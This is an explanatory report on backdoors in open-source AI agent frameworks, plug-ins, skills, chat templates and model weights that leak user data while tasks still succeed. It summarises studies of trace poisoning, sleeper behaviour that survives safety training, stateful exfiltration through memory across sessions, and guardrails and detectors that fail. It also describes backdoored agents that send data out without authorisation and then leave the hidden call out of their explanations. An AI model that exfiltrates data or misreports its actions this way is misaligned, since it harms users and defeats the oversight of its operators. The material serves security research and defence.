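# Backdoored open-source agent frameworks and plug-ins that leak data during normal work

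## What an open-source agent is made of and where a backdoor can sit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model calls tools to take steps such as searching a database, opening a file or sending a message, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Developers often assemble agents from open-source parts. The agent framework is the code that connects the model to tools, memory and accounts and runs the loop of steps. Plug-ins are third-party add-ons that give the agent new abilities, and the model itself may be a file that anyone can download. Strangers write most of these parts, but the parts run with the installer's accounts and keys.

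A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a component that otherwise works as advertised. Some backdoors wait for a trigger, an input or condition that switches them on, while others are always active. A backdoor that leaks during normal work sends private data to someone not authorised to have it (exfiltration) while the agent completes its task correctly, so the user has no failure to investigate.

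The supply of third-party parts has grown quickly. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in November 2025, gathered more than 330,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. Public marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major marketplaces require no security review before a skill is published.

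Much of this software is distributed as packages, which the Python Packaging User Guide defines as versioned archives that a user downloads and installs. A registry is a public site from which people install packages or plug-ins, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and ClawHub for OpenClaw skills. A dependency is a package that another package needs, so the installer fetches both. Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version or file hash, so that the installer does not automatically switch to new releases. A build pipeline, often called CI/CD, automatically tests, packages and publishes software.

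### One order, from question to reply

Suppose a small online shop runs a support agent on its own server. A customer emails to ask where her parcel is. The framework collects the message from the shop's mailbox and adds the shop's standing instructions and a list of available tools. A template combines all this into a single text in the model's input format. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to look up the order number.

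The framework passes the request to a plug-in, which logs in to the shop's database and returns the customer's name, address, purchases and delivery status. Next the model loads a skill that explains how the shop writes about late parcels. It drafts an email with the new delivery date and calls a second plug-in to send it from the shop's account. The job takes a few seconds and passes the customer's data through six kinds of component: framework code, dependencies, plug-in code, plug-in instructions, the prompt template and the model weights.

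Besides the customer's record, the agent needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to accounts and services. An API key identifies the shop's software to the model provider or the courier. A session token proves that a login has already taken place, so whoever holds it can often skip the password. The mailbox contains other customers' letters and perhaps password-reset messages for the shop's other accounts. OpenClaw agents also keep memory between sessions. Wang and colleagues describe a local database of recent conversations and a longer-term store of user preferences.

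A stolen credential gives a thief whatever access the shop granted it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against tokens that cover all files or a whole database from the start, because a thief can use such a token on resources unrelated to the original task. A key can also keep working after the task ends, until the shop revokes it.

### The code: framework, dependencies and plug-ins

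The framework can see more of the agent's data than any of the other five parts. A team of maintainers writes it, usually with contributions from outsiders, and the shop's developer installs it from a registry or a code repository. In OpenClaw, a gateway maintains connections to chat channels and model providers and handles authentication. A runtime plans the steps and invokes tools, and other modules manage memory and access the computer's files, terminal and browser. Code in the framework can read the customer's question, the order record, the draft email and the keys. A backdoor there might be a few extra lines in the function that receives tool results, which send a copy of them to an outside address. The copying would need no tool call, so the agent's record of its calls would look normal.

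Dependencies are in the same position, but users give them far less attention. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that frameworks rely on dozens of Python packages. The shop's developer probably chose none of them, because they are installed automatically. Once the framework loads a dependency, the dependency's code normally runs inside the same process, with access to the same memory, files and settings. The survey lists three ways in for an attacker: a package with a name close to a well-known one, a hijacked maintainer account, and a malicious update to a legitimate package. The poisoned releases of LiteLLM, a library that gives agents access to many model providers, show that such attacks happen in practice. A backdoor in a dependency may have nothing to do with the package's stated purpose, since even a date-formatting library can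 read a key file.

Plug-in code comes from an even wider group of authors: companies that want agents to use their services, hobbyists, and anyone else with an account on a registry. In the example, both plug-ins are MCP servers, programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard published in November 2024. Under the protocol, the agent's client software starts a local server as a separate process and exchanges messages with it, one per line. The order plug-in therefore receives the order number and the database key, and the email plug-in receives the address, the text and the mail credential.

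Running plug-ins as separate processes only partly limits this access. The official Python client withholds most of the computer's environment variables, the named settings in which developers often store keys. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* documentation shows that it passes on only a short default list plus whatever the user adds for that plug-in. But a local server runs with the same privileges as the client unless the user confines it, so it can generally open the files the client can open, including key files. A server on somebody else's machine can't open the shop's files this way, though it still receives everything the agent sends to it. A backdoor in the email plug-in could be as small as a hidden extra recipient on each message.

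A skill's author may also bundle scripts, which the agent can run without reading. Li and colleagues point out that a script's output enters the model's working text but its source code never does. If a bundled script formats the delivery date correctly and also copies the order record elsewhere, the model receives only the formatted date.

### The text and the model

Plug-in instructions are ordinary prose, so writing them takes no programming skill. They reach the shop through a marketplace, a shared repository or a colleague's folder. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how an agent loads skills in stages. At start-up, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any user message. It reads a skill's full instructions when the skill seems relevant, and opens further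 files as needed. MCP servers also supply text, in their tool descriptions.

A skill's written instructions act only through the model, so they can do only what the model can do with its tools. A backdoor in the late-parcel skill might be disguised as an extra "quality check" that tells the agent to submit each draft, with the customer's full record, to an outside service. A reviewer might mistake it for a clumsy but legitimate step.

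The approval process makes this worse. Li and colleagues distinguish the actions that a skill declares from all the actions open to an agent. A user who installs a skill has only the declared actions in mind, but installation gives the skill access to all of them in every later session. The shop's skill declares that it drafts letters, but it can also read the order database and send mail. Skill authors can list the tools that a skill may use, but the standard does not require software to enforce the list, and only some products do. Approval is also tied to the skill's identity rather than to a fixed version of its contents, so it still applies if someone later changes the instructions.

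The prompt template, or chat template, is easier to overlook. It is a small program that arranges the system instructions, the user's messages and the tool results into one continuous sequence, in the format on which the model was trained. It runs on every call to the model. The model's developer normally writes the original template, but many users download a copy of the model that somebody else has compressed and repackaged. Many such copies use GGUF, a format that bundles the weights and template into one file. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in April 2026, spread across about 180,000 repositories and containing 3,130 distinct templates. Some software registries support signed records of origin, but there is no equivalent for templates.

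A backdoored template checks whether the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. If it does, the template places a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt; otherwise, its output is identical to the original's. Fogel and colleagues needed fewer than ten added lines to do this, in templates that can run to hundreds. The template reads the whole conversation but cannot send data itself. Instead, the model receives the hidden instruction as if the operator had written it and carries it out with the agent's tools. Organisations also share system prompt templates, and a compromised collection could distribute hidden instructions to every agent that uses it.

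Model weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. A company or research group usually trains the base model, and others fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) and publish the result on the same sharing sites. The model processes everything in the prompt, including the order record once the plug-in returns it, but it can act only through the tools the framework provides.

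Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, describe how a backdoored model would leak data. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and uploads it as a specialist assistant for some profession. When a question contains a certain combination of ordinary terms from that field, the model calls the memory tool, encodes the stored personal details, and puts them in the address of what looks like a search request. The attacker's server receives the request and returns plausible search results. The attack requires an agent with both a memory tool and a fairly free outbound connection, a combination that Zhang and Pei consider common in self-hosted agents. They accept that centrally hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed. Where these conditions hold, a code review is little help because the rule that triggers the leak exists only in the model's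 weights.

### Why the task still comes out right

A backdoored agent can leak data and still do its work correctly. It can send a customer's order record to an attacker and use the same record to tell the customer the right delivery date. Attackers have good reason to keep the work correct, since users uninstall plug-ins that fail. The email plug-in postmark-mcp, for example, delivered its users' messages while sending hidden copies to an outsider.

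When the backdoor is in the model, the attacker also has to train the model to answer correctly. Each of Zhang and Pei's training examples with the trigger pairs the theft with a helpful answer to the user's question, and they mixed in matched examples without the trigger so that the model would behave normally without it. If the software allows several tool calls at once, the model can issue a real search together with the theft disguised as a search.

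A test of whether the agent finished the job, however thorough, therefore can't show whether it leaked data, since the customer got her email either way. A leak shows up in side effects, such as an unexpected recipient, a file the task did not require, or a connection to an unfamiliar address. Even these can be ambiguous when the agent's ordinary work includes searching the web and sending mail.

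### Backdoors, vulnerabilities and prompt injection

Reports of insecure agents often mix planted backdoors with two other problems that need different remedies. One is the accidental vulnerability, a mistake in code written without malicious intent. It may never leak anything, because someone has to find and reach it first. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub for unintentional flaws and confirmed 315 skills, about 0.6 per cent, in which input from the agent could reach a place where the skill's own code executes commands. Confirmed credential leaks were rare, and known flaws in the skills' dependencies were seldom reachable in practice. These figures do not show how many skills are malicious.

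Both problems can occur in chat templates. In 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program for running models locally, that let a malicious template execute code on the user's machine. Confining the template to a sandbox, a restricted environment, fixes that flaw but does not stop the backdoor that Fogel and colleagues describe, because the backdoor uses only the ordinary text-handling features that every compliant program must support.

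Indirect prompt injection can work even when no component of the agent is malicious or altered. Wang and colleagues use the term for malicious instructions in outside content, such as a webpage, an email or a retrieved document, that the agent mistakes for part of its task. For example, someone could send the shop a complaint with a hidden line asking the agent to list other customers' addresses, and the shop would have no bad component to uninstall.

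Skills are hard to classify as either backdoors or prompt injection, because their instructions are text that the agent is supposed to obey. Li and colleagues classify malicious directions in a skill's own files as direct prompt injection. But the shop has installed those directions as part of a component, they return in every session that uses the skill, and removing the skill normally removes them, so they fit the definition of a backdoor. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, classifies only attacks with a trigger as backdoors and puts other malicious packages and skills under supply-chain attacks. Its backdoor count would therefore exclude an always-active plug-in that copies mail.

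### Launch-time and task-time leaks

Backdoors also differ in when they send data out. A launch-time leak starts when someone installs or launches the software. The hidden code searches the machine for keys, tokens and settings and sends them out. It doesn't need a model to do this, and it may do it before the agent has handled its first message.

Package tools have made such leaks easy. Until recently, npm let every package it installed, including dependencies of dependencies, run its own script on the user's machine. *npms defaults are bad* (2026) describes a compromised release of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, in which the attacker added a dependency whose install script put remote-control malware on the computer. npm version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, blocks these scripts unless the user allows them.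 But a malicious package can still act when a program loads it.

Python has a comparable opening at start-up. An installed package can include a .pth file, and Python executes certain lines in it each time it starts, before running the user's own program. Warsaw (2026), in *PEP 829*, notes that recent supply-chain attacks used this feature and proposes phasing it out over three years. Packages will still be able to run code at start-up, but they will have to name a function in a separate file, which is easier to audit. Python's Steering Council accepted the plan but cautioned in the *PEP 829* discussion that the change does not materially alter the broader threat.

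A task-time leak happens through the agent's own tool calls. When the agent looks up an order or sends an email, the malicious component copies the contents of the call or induces the model to make an extra one. A task-time backdoor can therefore collect each new customer's record as the agent handles it, while launch-time code takes whatever is stored on the machine that day. Launch-time code can also expose later data if it steals a mail credential, which may still open the same mailbox afterward.

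| Component | Leak at installation or launch | Leak during a task |
|---|---|---|
| Framework code and dependencies | Yes, through install scripts or start-up code | Copies prompts and tool results inside the agent's process, with no extra tool call |
| Plug-in code | Yes, when the client starts the server | Copies the contents of the calls it handles |
| Plug-in instructions | Not alone; a person or agent must follow them | Lead the model to make an extra or altered tool call |
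| Prompt template | Not if the software confines it properly | Inserts an instruction that leads the model to make the call |
| Model weights | Only if the file format lets loading run code | The model makes the call itself |

Both patterns appear in the research literature. Of the 284 distinct attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues extracted, 11 began in a skill's files and activated when the skill was installed, loaded or updated. Another 33 began in a tool's description and activated when the agent selected or called a tool, and 13 began in model weights, add-on weights or templates and stayed inactive until triggered. These figures count attacks described in research, so they are weak evidence of how often each occurs in deployed agents.

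Which tests can catch a backdoor depends on when it acts. Installing a package on an isolated machine and watching its connections may expose a leak at launch within minutes. The same test would miss a backdoor in the shop's email plug-in that acts only when a message is sent, or one in the model unless someone happened to ask a question that triggered it.

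## Laboratory experiments with backdoors in the agent's model

A backdoor in model weights leaves no code or instructions for a reviewer to read, so researchers study such backdoors by building their own. They train a model to misbehave under a chosen condition, run it as an agent on standard test tasks, and count how often it leaks data. These experiments can show what an attacker could achieve and which checks would miss the backdoor, but not how many published models contain one.

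### History

Experiments with backdoored agents began in 2024. That February Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, distinguished three forms of backdoor. In two of them the backdoor changes the outcome, and the trigger is either in the user's request or in something the agent reads while working, such as search results. In the third, the agent takes a malicious intermediate step, such as always calling one particular translation service, but still gives the correct final answer. Later that year Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, fine-tuned three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to download a malicious program, click a hidden button or buy a chosen product when a trigger appeared. The attacks worked in at least 85 per cent of triggered tests, and in 90 per cent or more after further training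 on clean data. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had found similar persistence in models that only wrote text. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these "sleeper agents" kept their backdoors through standard safety training. In some cases, training against the unsafe behaviour taught the models to recognise their triggers better and hide the behaviour.

### A model with a hidden switch

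In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) turned from these early demonstrations to data theft and the way developers now train agents. An ACM conference published the study in 2026.

They describe an agent as a policy, a rule that takes an observation *o* (whatever the agent currently sees, such as a webpage or a tool result) and assigns a probability to each possible action. Successful poisoning produces a single model with two policies inside it:

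π(o) = π†(o) if o contains the trigger t

π(o) = π₀(o) otherwise

Here π₀ is the normal policy, which does what the user asked, and π† is the malicious one. In the online shop, *t* might be an ordinary sentence in a customer's record. The support agent would leak the data of any customer whose record contained that sentence and handle all other customers normally.

The attacker wants the malicious policy to take over reliably and the agent to remain useful. Boisvert and colleagues measured success at each aim separately. The attack success rate is the share of test tasks in which the agent performs the malicious action, which in most of their experiments meant sending the user's data to an address the attacker chose. The task success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes. They call an attack stealthy when both rates are high.

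### Three ways to plant the switch

Developers usually fine-tune an existing base model on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers have a large "teacher" model attempt the tasks and then train a smaller "student" model on its traces. Boisvert and colleagues tested an attack on each part of this process.

In direct data poisoning, the attacker poses as a data supplier. Most of the traces are sound, but in a few of them the agent encounters the trigger and then leaks data. A developer who trains a model on these traces teaches it to leak data when the trigger appears.

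The attacker can instead publish a base model that already has the backdoor. The developer downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data, which may or may not remove the backdoor.

Boisvert and colleagues present the remaining route, environment poisoning, as new. The attacker has no access to the developer's data or model, and only places hidden instructions on a webpage or in a tool's output that the teacher agent will read. If the teacher follows them, its trace records the malicious step. The student later learns that step as correct behaviour, so a prompt injection that would otherwise have affected one run becomes part of the student model.

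None of these attacks requires the attacker to know the developer's training settings, but the attacker does need to know the agent's command format, because a malformed command would fail.

### The test tasks

The experiments used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In τ-Bench, the agent works in customer service for a retailer or an airline and uses tools to look up and change orders, while another model plays the customer. The retail part has 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks, and the airline part has 25 of each. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks that an agent carries out in a web browser. Boisvert and colleagues ran each τ-Bench experiment three times and each web experiment twice. Their student models were Qwen-2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion.

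A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the traces for the retail experiments, and the researchers kept about 4,000 successful ones. In some of these, they inserted a trigger that reads like routine privacy wording in a customer record. The agent's next step in the trace is to send the customer's name, address, payment details and order numbers to an outside server. It then continues with the customer's request.

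The web experiments started from an existing collection of 45,000 browsing steps. The trigger was a passage about website accessibility in a page element that people can't see but the agent reads. The stolen information was the task the user had given the agent.

### How little poison it takes

In the retail setting, 100 poisoned traces, or 2.5 per cent of the data, gave an attack success rate of 97.1 per cent. With 40 poisoned traces the backdoor did not form, and with 80 it worked in only 1 per cent of tests. For the web agent, the smallest number that had any effect was 225 poisoned steps, and 454 steps, about 1 per cent of the data, raised the success rate to 99.1 per cent.

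Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. With 200 poisoned traces, the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked data in about 99.7 per cent of tests. The 3-billion-parameter model leaked in 47 per cent, and its rate approached theirs only when a quarter of its training data was poisoned.

The backdoor also worked on tasks for which the attacker had supplied no examples. When Boisvert and colleagues gave airline tasks to the 7-billion-parameter retail agent, it leaked data in 82 per cent of triggered tests. The 3-billion-parameter model did so in 1 per cent. A developer therefore can't assume that a backdoor planted through training data for one kind of task will affect only that kind of task.

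The trigger's wording strongly affected how often the attack worked. With 5 per cent of the web data poisoned, a natural-sounding trigger about 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) worked in 98.2 per cent of tests, compared with 8.4 per cent for a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length. Poisoning 25 per cent of the data raised the random trigger's success rate to 59 per cent but cut the agent's task success rate from 21.6 to 11.4 per cent. An attacker therefore has good reason to use ordinary prose, which a human reviewer is also less likely to question.

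### Further training leaves the backdoor in place

To test backdoored base models, Boisvert and colleagues trained heavily poisoned agents further on clean data. The retail agents received between 1,000 and 5,000 clean examples, 70 from the airline tasks and the rest from a general collection of tool calls. Attack success stayed above 90 per cent.

In the web experiment, attack success remained at 100 per cent even though the developer had a better chance of removing the backdoor. The clean data was the same collection the attacker had poisoned, with every malicious step removed, so it covered exactly the situations in which the model had learned to leak.

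Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Boisvert and colleagues did this with a retail agent whose training data was 5 per cent poisoned, using 200 clean tasks and rewarding only task completion. After three rounds, task success rose from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent.

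The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so the agent had no occasion to leak data and the training had nothing to correct. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and then finished the job would have earned the full reward. Boisvert and colleagues suggest rewarding or penalising individual steps instead, but did not test this.

### Poisoning the places where a teacher agent works

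For the environment attack on the retail agent, the researchers added hidden instructions to the output of what looked like a compliance logging tool. In this environment, the teacher model produced 200 poisoned traces out of 4,000.

The web version had to get past two stages of automated filtering. Copies of a Llama model explored websites, another copy wrote a goal to match their actions, and a further copy scored how well the actions fitted that goal. The pipeline kept only high-scoring traces, but 1,242 of the 54,000 steps in the resulting training set (2.3 per cent) were poisoned. The filters checked whether the traces made sense, so a coherent trace containing a leak could pass.

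After training, the retail student leaked in 100 per cent of tests and the web student in 92 per cent. The trigger was the injected instruction itself, so the leaks could have been the result of ordinary prompt injection. To check, Boisvert and colleagues showed the same text to the student models before the poisoned training. The models leaked in 17 per cent of retail tests and 41 per cent of web tests. The training was therefore responsible for most of the retail result and about half of the web result.

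The experiment used the same text in training and testing, so it does not show whether the students would also obey an injection worded differently. This trigger is also easier to notice than the privacy wording in the direct attack, because it contains an explicit order and the privacy wording contains no request.

### Why task success does not reveal the backdoor

The leak adds one step to the agent's work and does not change the others. The 7-billion-parameter retail model completed 22.6 per cent of tasks before any fine-tuning and 35.4 per cent after fine-tuning on data that was 5 per cent poisoned. A developer who compared the two would see a clear improvement and a reason to deploy the new model.

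The same model trained only on clean data completed 41.7 per cent. A developer who has unknowingly bought poisoned data has no clean version of the model for comparison, and so cannot use the six-point difference as a warning sign. Over 345 test runs, a difference of this size could also be due to chance. With half the data poisoned, the figure was 39.1 per cent, even closer to that of the clean model.

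In a different attack, Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to go to an attacker's website when it saw the trigger. The agent did so in 69 per cent of tests, but it completed only 5 per cent of its tasks, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for similar agents that leaked data. Once the agent leaves the site where it was working, it usually can't finish the task, so users would soon notice that something was wrong.

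These agents were weak to begin with. The web agents failed about five tasks in six, and even the largest retail model completed only about half. Occasional extra failures are hard to notice in agents that fail this often, so the experiments do not show how visible a backdoor would be in an agent that almost always succeeds.

### Defences that failed

A developer might screen the data for poisoned samples before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested this with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text or actions. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of poisoned samples the guardrail caught, and the second is the percentage of harmless samples it wrongly flagged (the false-positive rate).

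| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning, web | Direct poisoning, retail | Environment poisoning, web | Environment poisoning, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |

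GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the harmless retail samples because customer service conversations are full of addresses and card details. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard flagged almost nothing.

AprielGuard did much better than the others on the poisoned web environment, with no false alarms. The attack text there is an open command to the agent, which a guardrail of this kind should recognise. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this still would not have protected the developer, because more than 370 poisoned steps would have remained after filtering, and 225 had been enough to produce some effect in the direct attack. Their estimate is reasonable, but it relies on a threshold from a different trigger. Retraining a model on the filtered data would test it properly.

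The researchers also used two guardrails, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, to inspect what the agent saw and did as it worked, and to stop the task at any sign of harm. Attack success against the retail agents stayed at 100 per cent. Against the web agents, the largest reduction was in the environment attack, from about 92 to 85 per cent.

The researchers tried a detector called Watch the Weights on backdoored base models. It subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model to find the main directions in which training changed them. It then measures how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with those directions during a set of harmless tasks, and flags any later task that falls outside that range. The detector caught every attack, but this means little because it also flagged 97 per cent of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100 per cent of harmless web tasks.

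Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the calibration data. The detector was calibrated mostly on general tool calls, so it flagged genuine airline tasks as suspicious. Better-matched data might reduce the false alarms, but a developer who installs someone else's model may not have such data.

The guardrails, by contrast, were weak because they judged inputs and actions largely in isolation. Sending a customer's address to an outside server is proper if the server belongs to the courier but theft if it belongs to a stranger. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a useful defence must consider the user's goal and the whole history of the task, as behavioural trace detectors try to do. Weak results are common in this literature. Truong-Le and colleagues found 278 direct tests of a safeguard against an attack on agents of any kind, and rated the protection as strong in only 32.

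### Backdoors that work across several sessions

All these attacks need the trigger, the data and a way to send the data out in the same session. If the shop gave its agent access to files in some sessions and to the network in others, but never to both at once, an ordinary backdoor could not send out the files it reads. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that gets around this separation by using the agent's memory.

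They describe the attack as a Mealy machine, a mathematical model of a device whose next state and output depend on its present state and input:

(s, σ) → (δ(s, σ), λ(s, σ))

In this notation, *s* is the stage the attack has reached and σ is the situation in the current session, including which tools are available. The function δ gives the next stage, and λ gives the action to take. The main attack has four stages: dormant, waiting to collect, waiting to send, and finished.

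When the trigger appears, the agent writes the current stage of the attack into its memory. In a later session with file access, it copies the target information into memory and updates the stage. Once it has network access in a session, it sends out the saved information. Whenever the tools it needs are missing, it leaves the memory unchanged and continues with the user's task.

No training example contained the whole attack. Dai and colleagues wrote separate examples for each step, each fitting within one session, and trained a single model on the mixed set. They relied on the agent's memory to connect the steps afterwards. They confirmed this by leaving out the examples for one step at a time. The missing step then failed in every test, while the others mostly kept working.

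The researchers tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in an agent built with LangChain, a popular open-source framework. The full five-session attack ran correctly in 71.7 to 94.7 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. In OpenClaw, both models they tested reached 85 per cent. When the trigger was absent, the LangChain agents attempted the final transmission in less than 1 per cent of runs, and the OpenClaw agents in 2 to 4 per cent.

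A more demanding version checks whether the stolen record is still current and, if not, fetches a new copy. Its success rate ranged from 26 per cent for the weakest model to 91 per cent for the best. The backdoors changed scores on a general knowledge test by less than one point, but the Llama model's score on a set of shopping tasks fell from 55 to 42, a drop that an owner might well notice.

The attack works only if the agent has lasting memory and the framework automatically adds that memory to the prompt of each new session, as OpenClaw does by default. The researchers typed the trigger, a random five-character string, into the first request. The tools returned controlled or simulated responses, so the results show that such an attack is possible but are weaker evidence of how reliably it would work in a busy deployment.

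Zhang and Pei, whose backdoored specialist assistant hid stolen details in a search request, suggest separating tools that read private memory from tools that send data out, so that no single run can use both freely. Dai and colleagues' attack suggests that separating these tools within each session is not enough if memory passes freely between sessions. However, the attack has to store its current stage and the stolen data in memory, where an owner could find them. Dai and colleagues recommend auditing how stored information affects later actions, but they have not measured how well this works.

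### How far the results reach

Boisvert and colleagues used models from 2024 that are small by present standards. Their experiments also concern models whose weights or training data an outsider can influence. Later studies have extended the results to newer open models, though not to much larger ones.

Zhang and Pei tested three models, the largest of which was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The backdoor activated on more than 94 per cent of triggered questions in every configuration, and scores on a conversation benchmark fell by less than 1 per cent. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their agents made the malicious call in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, usually alongside the correct call.

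These studies also used more practical triggers. In the direct poisoning experiments, Boisvert and colleagues placed the trigger in the test pages and tool results, but a real attacker would have to find a way to get it in front of the agent. Zhang and Pei used ordinary terms from the user's field as triggers, so an attacker would not have to do this. A single word set off the backdoor in about 1 per cent of unrelated questions, and combinations of two or more words did so in at most 0.3 per cent.

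Pallakonda and colleagues used the date as the trigger. Their agents behave normally until the system clock reaches a chosen year, and then leak data on almost every request. The attacker does not have to do anything after publishing the model, and a user who tests it before that year will find nothing wrong.

In tests at the most predictable setting, their agents also never mentioned the malicious call in their replies. The original models, shown the same call in the conversation, mentioned it in over 90 per cent of their replies. No part of the training rewarded leaving the call out, but the researchers had inserted it into otherwise clean conversations without changing the replies, so the models learned from replies that didn't mention it.

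The number of poisoned examples needed varies widely between studies. Across 161 training runs on the smaller Qwen3 model, Pallakonda and colleagues never obtained a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at about 1,000. Boisvert and colleagues needed 100 traces. The two groups used different models, tasks and training methods, so neither number is a general safety limit, but both found a sharp threshold in the number of poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that adding clean data helped the attacker rather than diluting the backdoor. In 31 of 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the backdoor almost never activated without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 models trained on fewer clean examples than poisoned ones.

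In the same study, Pallakonda and colleagues found some promising ways to detect the backdoor. When they ran the models at a high temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, the backdoored models made the malicious call in 2 to 4 per cent of requests without the trigger, while models trained only on clean data never did. However, the researchers knew which call to look for, and a real defender would not. Training had also changed the weights of poisoned models more than those of clean models, but using this as a test requires training a clean model with the same recipe for comparison. A monitor that checked each tool call caught the theft every time with a false-positive rate of 1.73 per cent, though the researchers tested it on only one malicious command.

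Each of these attacks needs a tool that can send data out. Boisvert and colleagues added a command for calling outside services to their web agent, and the leak could not have happened without that command or something like it. They point out that an approved email connector could serve the same purpose. The shop's support agent has one. Pallakonda and colleagues needed only a command line, which is a standard tool for coding agents. Limits on outbound connections could therefore matter as much as whether the model has a backdoor.

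Estimates of how much data an attacker could collect over a long conversation are less certain than the activation rates. In Zhang and Pei's design, search results from the attacker's server contain subtle hints that lead the agent to draw out missing details. They estimate that five turns would yield nearly 8 of 10 items in a user's profile if the user always played along. The estimate falls to 0.8 items if the conversation has only a one-in-four chance of continuing in a useful direction at each turn. Zhang and Pei calculated these figures from single-turn success rates and did not observe them in conversations with real users.

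None of these studies reports a data-stealing backdoor in the weights of a model released for real use. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) cites malicious models from public sites, but these ran harmful code when a user loaded the file. The weight backdoors it cites are researchers' demonstrations. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because the usual checks on a downloaded model, such as benchmark scores and a period of trouble-free use, would not have exposed the backdoors in these experiments.

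## Laboratory experiments with backdoors in the software and text around the model

An attacker who poisons training traces has to wait for a developer to train on them. An attacker who changes what the model reads, or what its tools do, doesn't have to wait and leaves the weights untouched. Researchers have tested such attacks using the prompt template packaged with a downloaded model, the descriptions that plug-ins supply, and the setup instructions that come with a software project. These backdoors should be easier to find than backdoors in weights because they are in readable text, but the usual checks on a model file or a plug-in often skip that text.

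### Prompt templates

A backdoored template adds a hidden instruction to the prompt only when the user's latest message contains the trigger. In a study first posted in February 2026, Fogel and colleagues used an ordinary text search to detect the trigger, which is more exact than the triggering of a backdoor in a model's weights. Because the prompt is otherwise unchanged, a behavioural test can find the backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger.

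Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to slightly over 70 billion parameters. They ran each model with the clean and the backdoored template, each with and without the trigger, to check that the trigger phrase alone did not cause the effect. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give subtly wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent when the backdoor was active and barely changed otherwise.

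Another experiment, closer to data theft, tested whether the template could put an attacker's web address into the model's answer. The models included the address in about 90 per cent of triggered answers when it was in plain view, 81 per cent when it was in a hidden comment, and 67 per cent when it was encoded. The results were similar in four programs for running models.

Larger models often followed the hidden instruction more closely. With the backdoor active, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 0.2 per cent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 19 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter version. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way, though they have not shown that better instruction-following is the cause.

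They then tried the attack on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent with over 70,000 stars on GitHub. They gave it CodeScout-14B, which they describe as the platform's flagship model, with a poisoned template. The trigger was a phrase a developer might naturally use when asking the agent to prepare an app for release. In five trials without the phrase, the agent built a clean web application. In five trials with it, the agent restructured the project, added build settings and updated the documentation, as a developer would expect, but also added a line to the web page that loaded a script from the attacker's server. Its explanation described the restructuring but didn't mention the script.

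When someone opened the finished application, the browser ran the script and sent out a login token for the developer's code editor, along with session data from an analytics service. The agent sent none of this data, so limiting its outbound connections might not have prevented the leak.

Another demonstration used browser-use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser. The agent's task was to buy two items from a mock shop. The backdoor activated when a card payment form appeared, so the user did not have to type a particular phrase. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, addresses and full card details to the researchers' server before filling in the form and completing the purchase. In three trials on a task that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they included too few trials to estimate reliably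 how often it would work.

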